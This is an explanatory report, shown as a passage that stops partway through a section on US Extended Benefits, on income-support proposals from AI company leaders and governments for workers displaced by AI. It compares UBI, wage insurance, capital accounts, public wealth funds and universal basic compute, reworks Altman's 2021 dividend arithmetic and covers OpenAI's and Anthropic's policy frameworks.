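# Income support proposals from AI company leaders and governments as machines take over work

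## What kinds of income support are being proposed?

Income support is money, or a substitute for it, that people receive when their earnings stop or fall short, such as an old-age pension or unemployment benefits. Heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and members of several national governments have proposed new forms of it, or larger versions of old ones, for people whose work AI takes over. Some want a regular payment to every person. Others would give each citizen a stake in the companies that own the machines, and many would extend programmes that date from the 1930s.

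The proposals address the same problem. Most households live on wages, and governments rely on taxing them. Writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that promotes basic income, Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, described paid employment as the main source of people's purchasing power and warned that businesses lose customers when that source shrinks. In the United States, payroll taxes finance Social Security pensions, hospital care for the elderly and state unemployment benefits. The economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. If a machine takes over a $60,000 job, the household loses the wage, and the public budget loses about $9,000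 a year in payroll taxes, plus any income tax, just as it starts to owe benefits.

When a machine replaces a worker, much of the income passes to the machine's owner, and US law taxes that kind of income more lightly than wages. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues modelled, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official projections for three decades, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. With a tax rate of about 15 percent on that gain, federal debt ends up lower than projected by 49 percent of GDP. If workers in the same households shared the gain, and it were taxed at their average rate of 25.9 percent, debt would end up lower by 94 percent of GDP. These results count against the claim that automation must bankrupt the state, though part of the improvement comes from assuming that public spending will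 lag behind growth. Programmes funded by payroll taxes would still come under strain, and existing taxes would reach a smaller share of the new wealth.

### Seven forms of support

| Form | Who receives it | How much | Condition | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Every person | The same regular sum for all | None | General taxes |
| Guaranteed income | A chosen group, usually people on low incomes | A regular sum, often $500 to $1,000 a month | Belonging to the group; no duty to work | So far, mostly charities and city budgets |
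| Unemployment insurance | People who lose a job that the programme covers | About half the old wage, up to a cap | Recent work and a search for a new job | Payroll taxes on employers |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Part of the gap between the old wage and the new | Holding the new job | General taxes or a payroll tax |
| Capital account | The person whose name is on the account | The deposits plus investment returns | Age limits or approved uses | Public deposits, private gifts, perhaps shares in AI companies |
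| Public wealth fund | Every citizen or resident | A share of the fund's returns | Citizenship or residence | Taxes, borrowing, resource revenue or company shares |
| Universal basic compute | Every person | A share of AI computing capacity | None | Unspecified |

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A 52-year-old American who lives alone and earns $60,000 a year ($1,154 a week) loses the job because an AI system now does the work, which economists call displacement.

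Unemployment insurance would pay first. Dynan and colleagues give the general rule as about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. For this worker, that comes to $577 a week, or $15,000 in all. Many workers would get far less because each state sets its own cap and duration, and gig workers mostly get nothing. Alabama's formula also yields $577 for this worker, but the state pays no more than $275 a week for at most 14 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026). The total is $3,850, a little over three weeks of the old wage. The maximum weekly benefit ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state, according to *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights. Sixteen states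 pay for fewer than 26 weeks, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research group. The average benefit in 2022 was about 43 percent of past wages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance (NASI, 2023).

Wage insurance starts only when the worker finds another job. Suppose someone who earned $60,000 takes a job that pays $40,000. A programme that covers half the gap for two years would add $10,000 a year, raising the worker's income to $50,000 until the payments end. The United States ran a small programme like this for people aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. It capped total payments at $10,000 per worker, and it has been closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

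A UBI of $15,000 a year, the figure that Dynan and colleagues use as an example, sits just below the poverty line for a single person. The worker would receive it for life. But the worker would have received it before the layoff too, so it does nothing to narrow the drop: income falls from $75,000 to $15,000, leaving aside whatever extra tax pays for the scheme. In the first year UBI and a full spell of unemployment insurance happen to pay the same sum, and from the second year only UBI pays anything. Much depends on what a UBI would replace. Research that Dynan and colleagues review found that swapping existing benefits for a UBI would move money towards childless, non-elderly, non-disabled households. The invented worker belongs to one of those, and would gain at the expense of people whom present programmes favour. Elon Musk's phrase "universal high income" refers to government payments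 large enough to give everyone a high standard of living. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat it as a UBI that takes a fixed share of an economy that has grown enormously. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.)

Guaranteed income resembles UBI but is limited to people who qualify. Mureithi recounts that in the best-known American trial, about 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. On those terms, the worker would get $12,000 a year, or $36,000 in total, but probably could not have joined while earning $60,000.

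The remaining forms of support give people property or the returns on it. A capital account is an investment account in one person's name. If the government had put $1,000 into one at the worker's birth, and it had earned 5 percent a year above inflation, it would now hold about $12,600, or eleven weeks' pay. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, recommends such accounts in its Economic Policy Framework. They need decades to compound, and Anthropic concedes that they do not cushion job losses that come soon. A public wealth fund invests collectively and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with oil money. The ChatGPT maker OpenAI has called for a fund that would reach even citizens with no money in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give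 each of about 340 million Americans under $120 a year, so the worker could live on the dividend only if the fund were many times larger.

Universal basic compute is the vaguest of the seven proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that each person get a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. Nobody has set the size of the share. The money a worker could raise by selling it would depend on the price of computing that day, and millions of other recipients might be selling too.

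On these figures, ownership looks like a poor substitute for cash, and its advocates mostly defend it on other grounds. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, rank the proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. UBI gives little, because people can vote for politicians who tax companies but must trust later politicians to keep paying. A wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, with a claim on dividends wherever the company moves. Individual shares give citizens direct ownership, without the state in between. The worry is that workers who can no longer strike may lose the political power that protects their payments. The best reason to doubt this, which Trammell and Ho also give, is that rich countries already make large and lasting transfers to old and disabled people, whose labour the market does not value much. People could also buy shares with a UBI. The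 case for handing out shares directly therefore depends on the chance that people would save too little, or on the harm to everyone if a few owners held nearly all the capital.

### A temporary shock or a lasting fall in the demand for labour

The right kind of payment depends a good deal on whether workers will be able to find other jobs. Anthropic distinguishes a "temporary shock", after which the labour market settles, from an "enduring restructuring", in which demand for human labour stays much lower. A temporary shock calls for support that governments withdraw as hiring recovers, while an enduring restructuring calls for permanent support.

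Dynan and colleagues model two scenarios. In the milder one, AI destroys jobs while new ones appear, and about 3 million Americans are out of work because of it at any given time. For this scenario they consider longer or larger unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retraining. In the harsher one, the unemployment rate gradually rises by 2 percentage points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4, and both changes are permanent. They add UBI, public jobs, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of companies only in the harsher scenario.

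The usual objections to cash support matter less when jobs are scarce. Longer unemployment benefits can slow the return to work, since people search harder as their benefits run out. That matters when there are vacancies to fill, but Dynan and colleagues note that when there are too few jobs for everyone, a fall in the number of people seeking work may not trouble policymakers much. Wage insurance, by contrast, is more useful when jobs are available. Studies of the American trade programme found that it raised employment and earnings in the short run, though Anthropic cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. It does nothing for people whom no employer will hire. Anthropic adds that some measures that help in a passing shock could do harm in a lasting one, by making income more dependent on employment when a country needs to make it less so.

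A shock that is temporary for an economy can last the rest of a 52-year-old's working life, far longer than 26 weeks of benefits would cover. When American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally recovered their employment, but almost entirely because newcomers took the new jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite both cases.

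Anthropic acknowledges that no one can be sure at the outset which case has begun. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, Cheng and Schaal (2026) expect several waves, each suited to different policies, and think the dispute between the two predictions has stalled the policy debate. As the arithmetic of the accounts shows, the forms of support best suited to a lasting fall take the longest to build, so governments would have to start them before they knew whether they were needed.

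Guaranteed public jobs are an alternative to cash if there is a lasting fall in work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues report, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a universal monthly payment.

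### Earlier versions of the idea

In March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It predicted that "cybernation", the joining of computers to automatic machines, would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour, and so break the system in which people get their share of that output through jobs. It called for an adequate income for every person as a right. The mass unemployment it warned of did not arrive, and the US rate averaged about 5 percent in 1964 and 3.5 percent in 1969. In 1966 a national commission on automation reported to Johnson that weak demand explained the unemployment of the time more than machinery did, but it still recommended a floor under family incomes.

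In August 1969, President Richard Nixon proposed a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a family earns more. His Family Assistance Plan would have paid $1,600 a year, roughly $14,000 in today's money, to a family of four with no other income. A family could earn $720 without losing any of the payment. Above that, the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $3,920. Nixon wanted to repair the welfare system, and the plan had little to do with automation. It covered only families with children, and most adults able to work had to register for work or training. The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and a revised version in 1971, but the Senate never agreed to it. Conservative senators thought it would discourage work, and some liberals thought $1,600 was far too little. One part of the proposal did become law in 1972, a federal minimum income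 for the elderly, the blind and the disabled.

The idea came back in Silicon Valley in January 2016, when Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced that the firm would fund a long study of basic income. Altman's reason was close to that of 1964, that technology would keep eliminating jobs while creating great wealth, and that some national version of the payment would probably follow. The people making this argument were now also financing the technology. The Y Combinator project grew into the $1,000-a-month trial. In June 2016, Swiss voters rejected a basic income by more than three to one.

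### From remark to law

Nixon's plan had the president's support and passed the House twice, but it never paid any family. Statements about AI and income vary widely in how firmly they commit the speaker, and a four-step scale helps sort them.

A remark is something a person says in an interview, on stage or in a post. It requires no spending, and the speaker can drop the idea without notice. Altman's universal basic compute is still at this step.

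Some published proposals commit their publishers to very little. When Anthropic published a set of economic policy ideas in October 2025, it said they did not necessarily represent its own positions, but its June 2026 framework makes recommendations in the company's own voice. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) falls between the two, presenting ideas the company called "early and exploratory" and inviting others to choose among them.

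The money that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed is for research and policy work, not income for displaced workers. In June 2026, Anthropic announced an initial $200 million to research AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*). OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 for work on its policy ideas.

When income support is written into law, people can enforce their claim to it for as long as the law stands. The trade programme's wage insurance became law but then lapsed. The unemployment benefit is the only sum in the 52-year-old's case that is based on a law now in force.

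## Why did Sam Altman and OpenAI move from cash payments to shared ownership?

Altman began moving away from plain cash years before April 2026, when he said he believed in basic income less than he once had and news outlets treated it as a change of mind. He asked for a study of cash payments in 2016, but by 2021 he wanted to pay Americans partly in company shares, and he has mostly favoured forms of ownership since. The plans have also become vaguer. His 2021 essay gives a tax rate and a sum per person, but OpenAI's 2026 paper gives neither.

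### Cash in 2016, shares by 2021

Altman (2016), in *Basic Income*, described the idea as "enough money to live on with no strings attached". His case was partly moral, since he thought people would one day find it ridiculous that societies had used fear of hunger to motivate work, and that equality of opportunity was impossible without some guaranteed income. He left researchers to find out whether people would play video games all day or make new things, and whether they would create more value than they received. He did not specify an amount or a tax, and he put the effect on the cost of living outside the study's scope. He still had doubts while Y Combinator was preparing the study, and in 2017 he acknowledged that people might simply stop working, according to Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley thinks he's found*.

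Five years later, Altman (2021), by then running OpenAI, named a source of money in an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". The title refers to the observation that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. He argued that as AI joins the workforce, the price of many kinds of labour falls towards zero and power shifts to the owners of capital. He thought progressive income tax had never dealt with inequality very well and would then do much worse. So he proposed taxing companies and land, the two assets he expected to hold most of the wealth, and using the proceeds to make every citizen an owner.

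Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, every company above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution, partly in dollars and partly in shares.

Altman wanted the fund to take shares in companies rather than a slice of their profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or book them abroad. Shares would also align people's interests, since a founder of Amazon and a citizen with a few Amazon shares from the fund would both want a higher share price. For land, he borrowed the nineteenth-century economist Henry George's argument that a plot gains value mostly because of the shops, transport and people around it, so the owner has a weak claim to keep the whole gain.

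### Redoing the sum

Altman projected that within a decade each adult would get about $13,500 a year. The steps are:

- US companies are worth $50 trillion, and this doubles in ten years to $100 trillion.
- Privately held land is worth $30 trillion, and this doubles to $60 trillion.
- The new tax lowers the combined $160 trillion by 15 percent, to $136 trillion.
- A tax of 2.5 percent on that raises $3.4 trillion a year.
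- Divided among 250 million adults, it comes to $13,600 each.

The arithmetic is right, give or take rounding, but only $5,100 of the $13,600 is cash. The other $8,500 is shares, which the recipient would have to sell to pay rent. Even if the recipient sold all the shares, the total would fall short of the poverty line for one person and replace less than a quarter of the $60,000 wage the 52-year-old lost.

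Some of the inputs are reasonable. The 2020 census counted 258 million adults, and Altman would pay only citizens, so 250 million is a fair estimate. A US government economist valued all land in the lower 48 states at about $23 trillion in 2009, which makes $30 trillion for private land in 2021 plausible. The $50 trillion for companies looks somewhat high. The World Bank valued listed American companies at about $41 trillion at the end of 2020, and Altman's tax would exempt companies below a threshold that he never set. Using $41 trillion instead lowers the dividend to about $12,100.

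The assumed doubling of company and land values matters far more, because half of the dividend comes from it. American share prices rose by roughly 6 percent a year over the century before the essay, nearly enough to double every decade, so Altman's assumption for companies was close to the historical record. He conceded that he was assuming land values would grow faster than in the past, because he thought AI would make investors value an asset in fixed supply more highly.

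The 15 percent fall in values is the weakest figure. Altman called it a reasonable assumption but did not derive it, and a standard valuation formula gives a much larger fall. In that formula, an asset's price equals its yearly income divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which the income grows. If companies pay out 4 percent of their value a year, the gap is 4 percentage points. A permanent tax of 2.5 percent of value widens it to 6.5, and the price drops to 4/6.5 of its old level, a fall of 38 percent. For the fall to be only 15 percent, companies would have to pay out about 14 percent of their value every year, several times what large companies do. The formula may overstate the fall, because it assumes that investors can earn the old return elsewhere. If the tax reached nearly everything they could buy, they might accept a lower return.

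| Assumption changed | Dividend per adult per year |
|---|---|
| None (Altman's figures, before rounding) | $13,600 |
| Values rise by half in ten years instead of doubling | $10,200 |
| The tax lowers values by 38 percent instead of 15 | $9,800 |
| Companies pay the tax but landowners do not | $8,500 |
| Values stay at their 2021 level | $6,800 |

Altman's timetable conflicts with his own launch plan. To soften the shock, he suggested applying the full 2.5 percent only after GDP had grown by 50 percent from the date of the law, and he noted that the last such rise had taken 13 years. At that pace, GDP would grow by about 37 percent in ten years, so the full rate would not yet apply. The $13,500 would therefore arrive on time only if Congress acted at once and AI sped up growth, although Altman presented the figure as achievable even without faster growth.

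He also expected the money to buy much more, because AI would make goods cheap. In the essay he asked readers to imagine housing, food and everything else halving in price every two years for decades. After ten years of that, $13,600 would buy what $435,000 buys now. Ordinary inflation of 2 percent a year would instead cut the $13,600 to about $11,200 in 2021 money. But the forecast that share prices would double is based on a century of inflation. If prices collapsed, the dollar value of companies might not double, and the cheque would be smaller even as each dollar bought more. Altman does not reconcile the two forecasts in the essay.

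Altman saw several practical problems with the tax. Companies might move abroad, so he would adjust the tax according to the share of their revenue that came from America. Others might stay private, so he would let their tax build up for a limited number of years and then collect it in cash if they were still private. He worried more that firms would pay money out to shareholders when they should be reinvesting it. He also feared that citizens would keep voting themselves bigger payments, so he proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the range of the tax.

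The American Equity Fund would have to give away everything it collects each year to make its planned payments, so despite its name it would not accumulate much. A fund that kept its capital and paid out 4 percent a year would need about $85 trillion to send every adult the same amount. OpenAI's later proposal is for a fund that invests, which is a large part of why the two plans are hard to compare.

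### Tokens and compute

Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a metal sphere to confirm that each is a distinct person and gives them a new cryptocurrency. The project, now called World, launched in July 2023 and was a private test of giving an asset to anyone who signed up. Altman suggested that its identity system might one day help distribute a basic income, since a program that pays every person once must stop people from signing up twice. He thought that was a long way off and had no clear idea who would provide the money. Early users outside the United States could claim 25 tokens, worth about $50 at the time. The same tokens would have sold for around $290 at their peak in March 2024 and for less than $25 a year later.

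In May 2024, Altman raised the idea of universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast. "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute," he said, referring to a future OpenAI model, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He reasoned that once AI is part of most economic activity, a share of a model's capacity could be worth more than money, because the holder would own part of what the model produces.

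Weeks points out in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that tenants cannot pay rent in compute. They would have to sell it, and the price could fall if Altman's own forecast is right. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he described a future in which companies sell intelligence like water or electricity, and spoke of a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet. If AI becomes as cheap as that suggests, a share of compute will be more useful to people who use it but bring in less money for people who have to sell it. Displaced workers with no business to run would probably have to sell.

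By 2025 Altman had turned against monthly cash payments. "I don't think it actually would be good for people," he told the podcaster Theo Von, and he asked for "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. He considered shared ownership necessary if a few companies hold the systems that create most of the value. If advanced AI is freely available to everyone, he said, people may earn more by using it and not need a share.

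Altman drew attention with remarks in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, on 30 April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He still called fixed cash useful and maybe a good idea in some ways. But he said it lacked "collective alignment of shared upside" as the balance between labour and capital shifts, as quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. He suggested collective ownership, which might take the form of compute, equities or something else, but did not choose among them.

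### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

OpenAI had already published its own list, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on 6 April. The 13-page paper contains 20 ideas, 11 about the economy and the rest about safety and oversight. Five of the 20 relate most directly to income.

The most ambitious proposal is a public wealth fund in which every citizen has a stake. It would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in the much wider set of firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Investing in both matters because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to the companies that build the models or to the hospitals, banks and factories that use them.

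OpenAI suggests that policymakers rely more on taxing capital, for example by raising taxes on company profits and on the capital gains of the richest, or by targeting lasting profits from AI (Fortune, 2026). It says they could also explore taxes related to automated labour. The aim is to keep programmes such as Social Security funded if wages shrink. OpenAI proposes no rates and does not define automated labour, which would be hard to do. Tax collectors can count industrial robots, but it is harder to measure the labour automated by a spreadsheet with a built-in AI model, which may do a tenth of the work of each of ten people.

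OpenAI's plan still includes cash as emergency relief. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a safety net in two stages. Governments would first make existing programmes, including unemployment insurance, food aid and Social Security, work reliably and at scale. They would then define a temporary package of cash, training and wage insurance that starts automatically when measures of disruption pass a set threshold. An automatic trigger avoids months of legislative debate over a recession while people run out of benefits. Those months would matter in Alabama, where the 52-year-old would exhaust unemployment insurance after 14 weeks.

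OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week at full pay, with output held constant. If the trial works, they would make the shorter week permanent or turn the saved hours into paid leave. Workers would have to produce 25 percent more per hour to match the output of a 40-hour week. Those who keep their jobs would share in the gains, but those who lose them would benefit only where a firm spreads the remaining work over more staff.

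The proposal closest to universal basic compute is a "Right to AI", under which governments would treat access to AI as basic infrastructure, like electricity. OpenAI's summary describes affordable access and training. The proposal does not include the tradable share that Altman described in 2024, so people could not turn their compute into income.

### What the paper leaves open

OpenAI does not say how large the wealth fund would be. It proposes only that governments and the AI industry work out together how to provide the initial money. To Vima reported that AI companies would pay part of the cost, but OpenAI's wording commits them only to a discussion. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a hostile but detailed commentary, still calls the fund perhaps the most substantive proposal in the document, then compares it with funds that have a source of money. Norway taxes oil profits at about 78 percent,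 and Alaska's constitution reserves a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for its fund.

How the fund would be governed is just as unsettled. Someone has to appoint the managers, decide whether the fund votes its shares, set the yearly payout and resist a government that wants to spend the capital. These choices determine whether citizens own anything in practice. In Norway, parliament sets the fund's mandate and the payouts finance public services, not individual dividends, as Weeks notes. An Alaska-style fund of the same size would send people cheques.

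The safety-net trigger has a similar gap. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* calls the design interesting but asks who chooses the measures and who pays when the trigger fires. It also raises the possibility that industry representatives will argue that the measures are misleading or the job losses temporary. Early in a downturn, it would be hard to tell whether the losses were temporary.

A former US Senate staff member told Fortune (2026) that Senate forums on AI had aired all of these ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that the ideas were not wrong but lacked mechanisms. Others the magazine consulted thought the paper improved on OpenAI's earlier efforts. Altman said of the ideas, "Some will be good. Some will be bad," and added that he wanted serious discussion to start. OpenAI has since given grants to outside groups for work on some of the gaps, including a comparison of ownership models and a study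 of tax options, with results due in 2027, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### Is a share better than a cheque?

Altman prefers ownership mainly because a share grows in value. If Congress fixes a basic income at $12,000 and the economy then triples in size, the recipient still gets $12,000 while the owners of AI companies become three times as rich, or more. "Everybody's got to participate in the upside," he told *The Atlantic*, according to JBizNews. This is a good argument against a fixed sum, but not necessarily for shares, since Congress could set the payment as a percentage of GDP so that it rises with the economy.

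Altman thinks that people want to feel they have a part in something that compounds, and that a monthly payment from the state won't give them that. He has not offered evidence that a dividend from a national fund would feel any different from a benefit cheque, and to the household both are deposits in a bank account. The political argument in his 2021 essay is stronger. Altman wrote that when an economy barely grows, politics turns into a fight in which people vote money away from each other, and that shared ownership would lead everyone to want the country to do well. He also wrote that government would have to balance the public's wish for higher share prices against protection of the environment and human rights. The same conflict applies to AI, because voters whose dividend depends on AI companies have a reason to oppose rules that would cost those companies money. *OpenAI wants to give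 us 5% of its success* calls these incentives perverse.

That commentary responded to the only number Altman has put forward since the April paper. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that in talks about a government stake he floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to a public fund. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion. Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, or a one-time $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get $5 a year, or $25 if five companies of that value took part. If OpenAI grew tenfold, its stake alone would provide $50 per person a year.

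The 2021 plan is much larger because it taxes nearly all corporate wealth and land every year. In its tenth year, companies would hand over shares worth about $2.1 trillion, fifty times the value of a single 5 percent gift from OpenAI. Over about 27 years, the original shareholders' stake in each company would fall by half. Ownership on that scale could support people, but investors would fight it because it is so large. A 5 percent gift is far easier for companies to accept, but it would not replace anyone's wage.

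Dividends also rise and fall with markets. A reviewer at Futurism complained that OpenAI's proposal would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts instead of expanding unemployment insurance. In the worst case, a crash would cut jobs and dividends at the same time. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, while unemployment was climbing from 5 to 10 percent. A fund can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by paying out a fixed share of its average value over several years.

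Supporters of ownership argue that a stake in the companies that own and use AI would work like insurance against automation. Those companies should be worth a great deal if AI does take over much of the work, so, unlike in an ordinary recession, shares in them would pay most when workers are losing their jobs. This depends on AI profits staying high, which is doubtful if intelligence is sold like water or electricity, as Altman has described. Strong competition among AI suppliers would push prices down towards cost, and most of the benefit would go to customers as cheaper services. Shares in the suppliers might then pay little, while workers without wages would still need cash for rent and anything else that had not become cheap.

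## What does Anthropic propose at each level of unemployment?

Anthropic also wants Americans to own shares in AI companies, but it does not expect the shares to cover people's living costs soon. For people who lose their jobs, it mainly proposes unemployment insurance that lasts longer when unemployment is high. It lists basic income among several ideas to study in case unemployment rises above any previous level in American history.

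### Nine ideas from October 2025

Anthropic began with *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists nine proposals, most of them from economists and policy researchers the company had consulted, and sorts them by how badly AI might hurt workers. Anthropic called them starting points and endorsed few of them, though it had long campaigned for faster permits for data centres and power lines, one of the nine.

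Some of the ideas would make sense in almost any scenario. American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposed grants of $10,000 a year for employers who create formal trainee positions. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that a firm can immediately deduct the full cost of an AI system from its taxable profit but faces limits on deducting the cost of training staff.

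If AI caused measurable job losses and wage cuts, the government could copy its old programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who outlined this version, suggested starting with about $700 million a year. In the milder scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI keeps 3 million people out of work, so each would get about $230, less than Alabama's maximum weekly unemployment benefit. Mittal and Manning would let the budget grow with the number of displaced workers, perhaps paid for by a tax on the AI revenue of very large companies.

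For the scenarios with the fastest change, Anthropic's ideas are public funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax and a low annual tax on business wealth. They do not include a basic income.

### Amodei's conditions for a basic income

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he suspected a large basic income would be only a small part of the answer to a world in which AI does most work. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). In the same interview he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including Anthropic, to help offset the job losses, according to a blogger's account in *UBI* (2025).

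Amodei set out a fuller position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026 together with the company's framework. He thinks a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale. In that case, a basic income could provide the support, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares and other assets. He also suggests capital accounts for everyone. He did not specify the size of the payment or the tax rate. He also did not define a relevant company, which could mean the few firms that build AI models or the many thousands that save money by using them.

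Amodei would try to save jobs first. He thinks people ultimately need meaning and purpose more than money, and that government cannot provide these directly but can slow the job losses and support people while society works out the rest. He would accept measures that make the economy less efficient, such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for the lost efficiency. This approach works only if the gains arrive at about the same time as the job losses. If firms cut staff while AI adds little to output, the government would have to pay for the tax breaks from an economy that had barely grown.

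### Three tiers

Anthropic's framework pairs each group of measures with a level of unemployment. The head counts in the table assume an American labour force of 170 million.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | 8.5 million | Capital accounts, eventually for everyone | Wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
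| About 10 percent | 17 million | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically | Basic needs relief, help for hard-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Over 42 million, if the peak is the 25 percent of 1933 | Still longer unemployment insurance, moving towards one flat benefit | Candidates for study: UBI, wealth funds, shares for workers, new taxes |

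The unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, so the first tier roughly describes the present. Anthropic based its recommendations on AI systems that existed then or would arrive within about a year, half of which had passed by December.

Anthropic proposes some preparation whatever the level of unemployment. The government would collect better data, partly by requiring AI companies to report how customers use their models and how this affects staff. A small government unit would watch for early signs of trouble. States would replace the old computer systems that many of them use for unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, those systems took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

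### About 5 percent: accounts, top-ups and tax credits

The federal government already opens investment accounts for some children. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults entering work and to people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and later to every adult of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. Anthropic notes in its online summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, and it would like them to hold stakes in AI companies too. It leaves open whether the companies would donate those shares or the government would buy them. AI companies would bear the cost if they donated the shares, but would gain a large new customer if the government bought them.

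Anthropic puts these slow-growing accounts in the lowest tier so that they start early, but older workers' accounts would still have little time to grow. If the 52-year-old received $1,000 now and it earned 5 percent a year above inflation, the worker would have about $2,080 at 67, less than two weeks of the old wage.

Wage insurance would help sooner. Anthropic cites American evidence that it pays for itself, because people who return to work sooner draw less in benefits and pay more in tax. That evidence comes from the trade programme, which could pay a worker at most $10,000. The 52-year-old would draw about that much in 17 weeks of unemployment benefit at $577 a week, so the top-up breaks even if it brings the worker back to work 17 weeks sooner, or somewhat less counting the taxes on the new wage. A more generous version would have to speed up the return by much more. Amodei describes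 wage insurance as paying the entire difference between the old salary and the new one. For a worker who went from $60,000 to $40,000, that would be $20,000 a year, more than the $15,000 cost of a full spell of benefits.

Retention tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different jobs instead of dismissing them. Anthropic acknowledges that such subsidies can prop up weak firms and attract fraud. The credits also do nothing for people who have not yet been hired, although the framework opens with evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests watching hiring to shift attention away from people who already have jobs. Training grants might reach more newcomers. Evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed,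 but Anthropic cites large income gains from short courses designed with particular employers.

The first-tier measures don't make unemployment benefits larger or longer. With the state's unemployment rate at 5 percent, Alabama could go on paying the 52-year-old no more than $3,850. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to labour unions, argues in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* that policymakers can act now to protect people who lose a job for any reason. Nobody would then have to show that AI caused a layoff. Anthropic's gradual approach makes some sense because people usually find work faster when unemployment is low, but that is little help to someone whose whole occupation is shrinking.

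### About 10 percent: longer benefits and basic needs relief

Since 1970, a federal programme called Extended Benefits has added weeks of unemployment insurance in states where joblessness is high. Anthropic objects that the programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to supplement it with emergency extensions.

The formula that triggers the extra weeks is part of the problem. In most cases a state's unemployment must be high and also clearly higher than in the previous year or two. If it rises and then stays high, it stops meeting the second condition, and the extra weeks end even though jobs are no easier to find. The standard version also counts only people drawing regular benefits, so it leaves out those who have used up their weeks. Both features would cause problems if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour.

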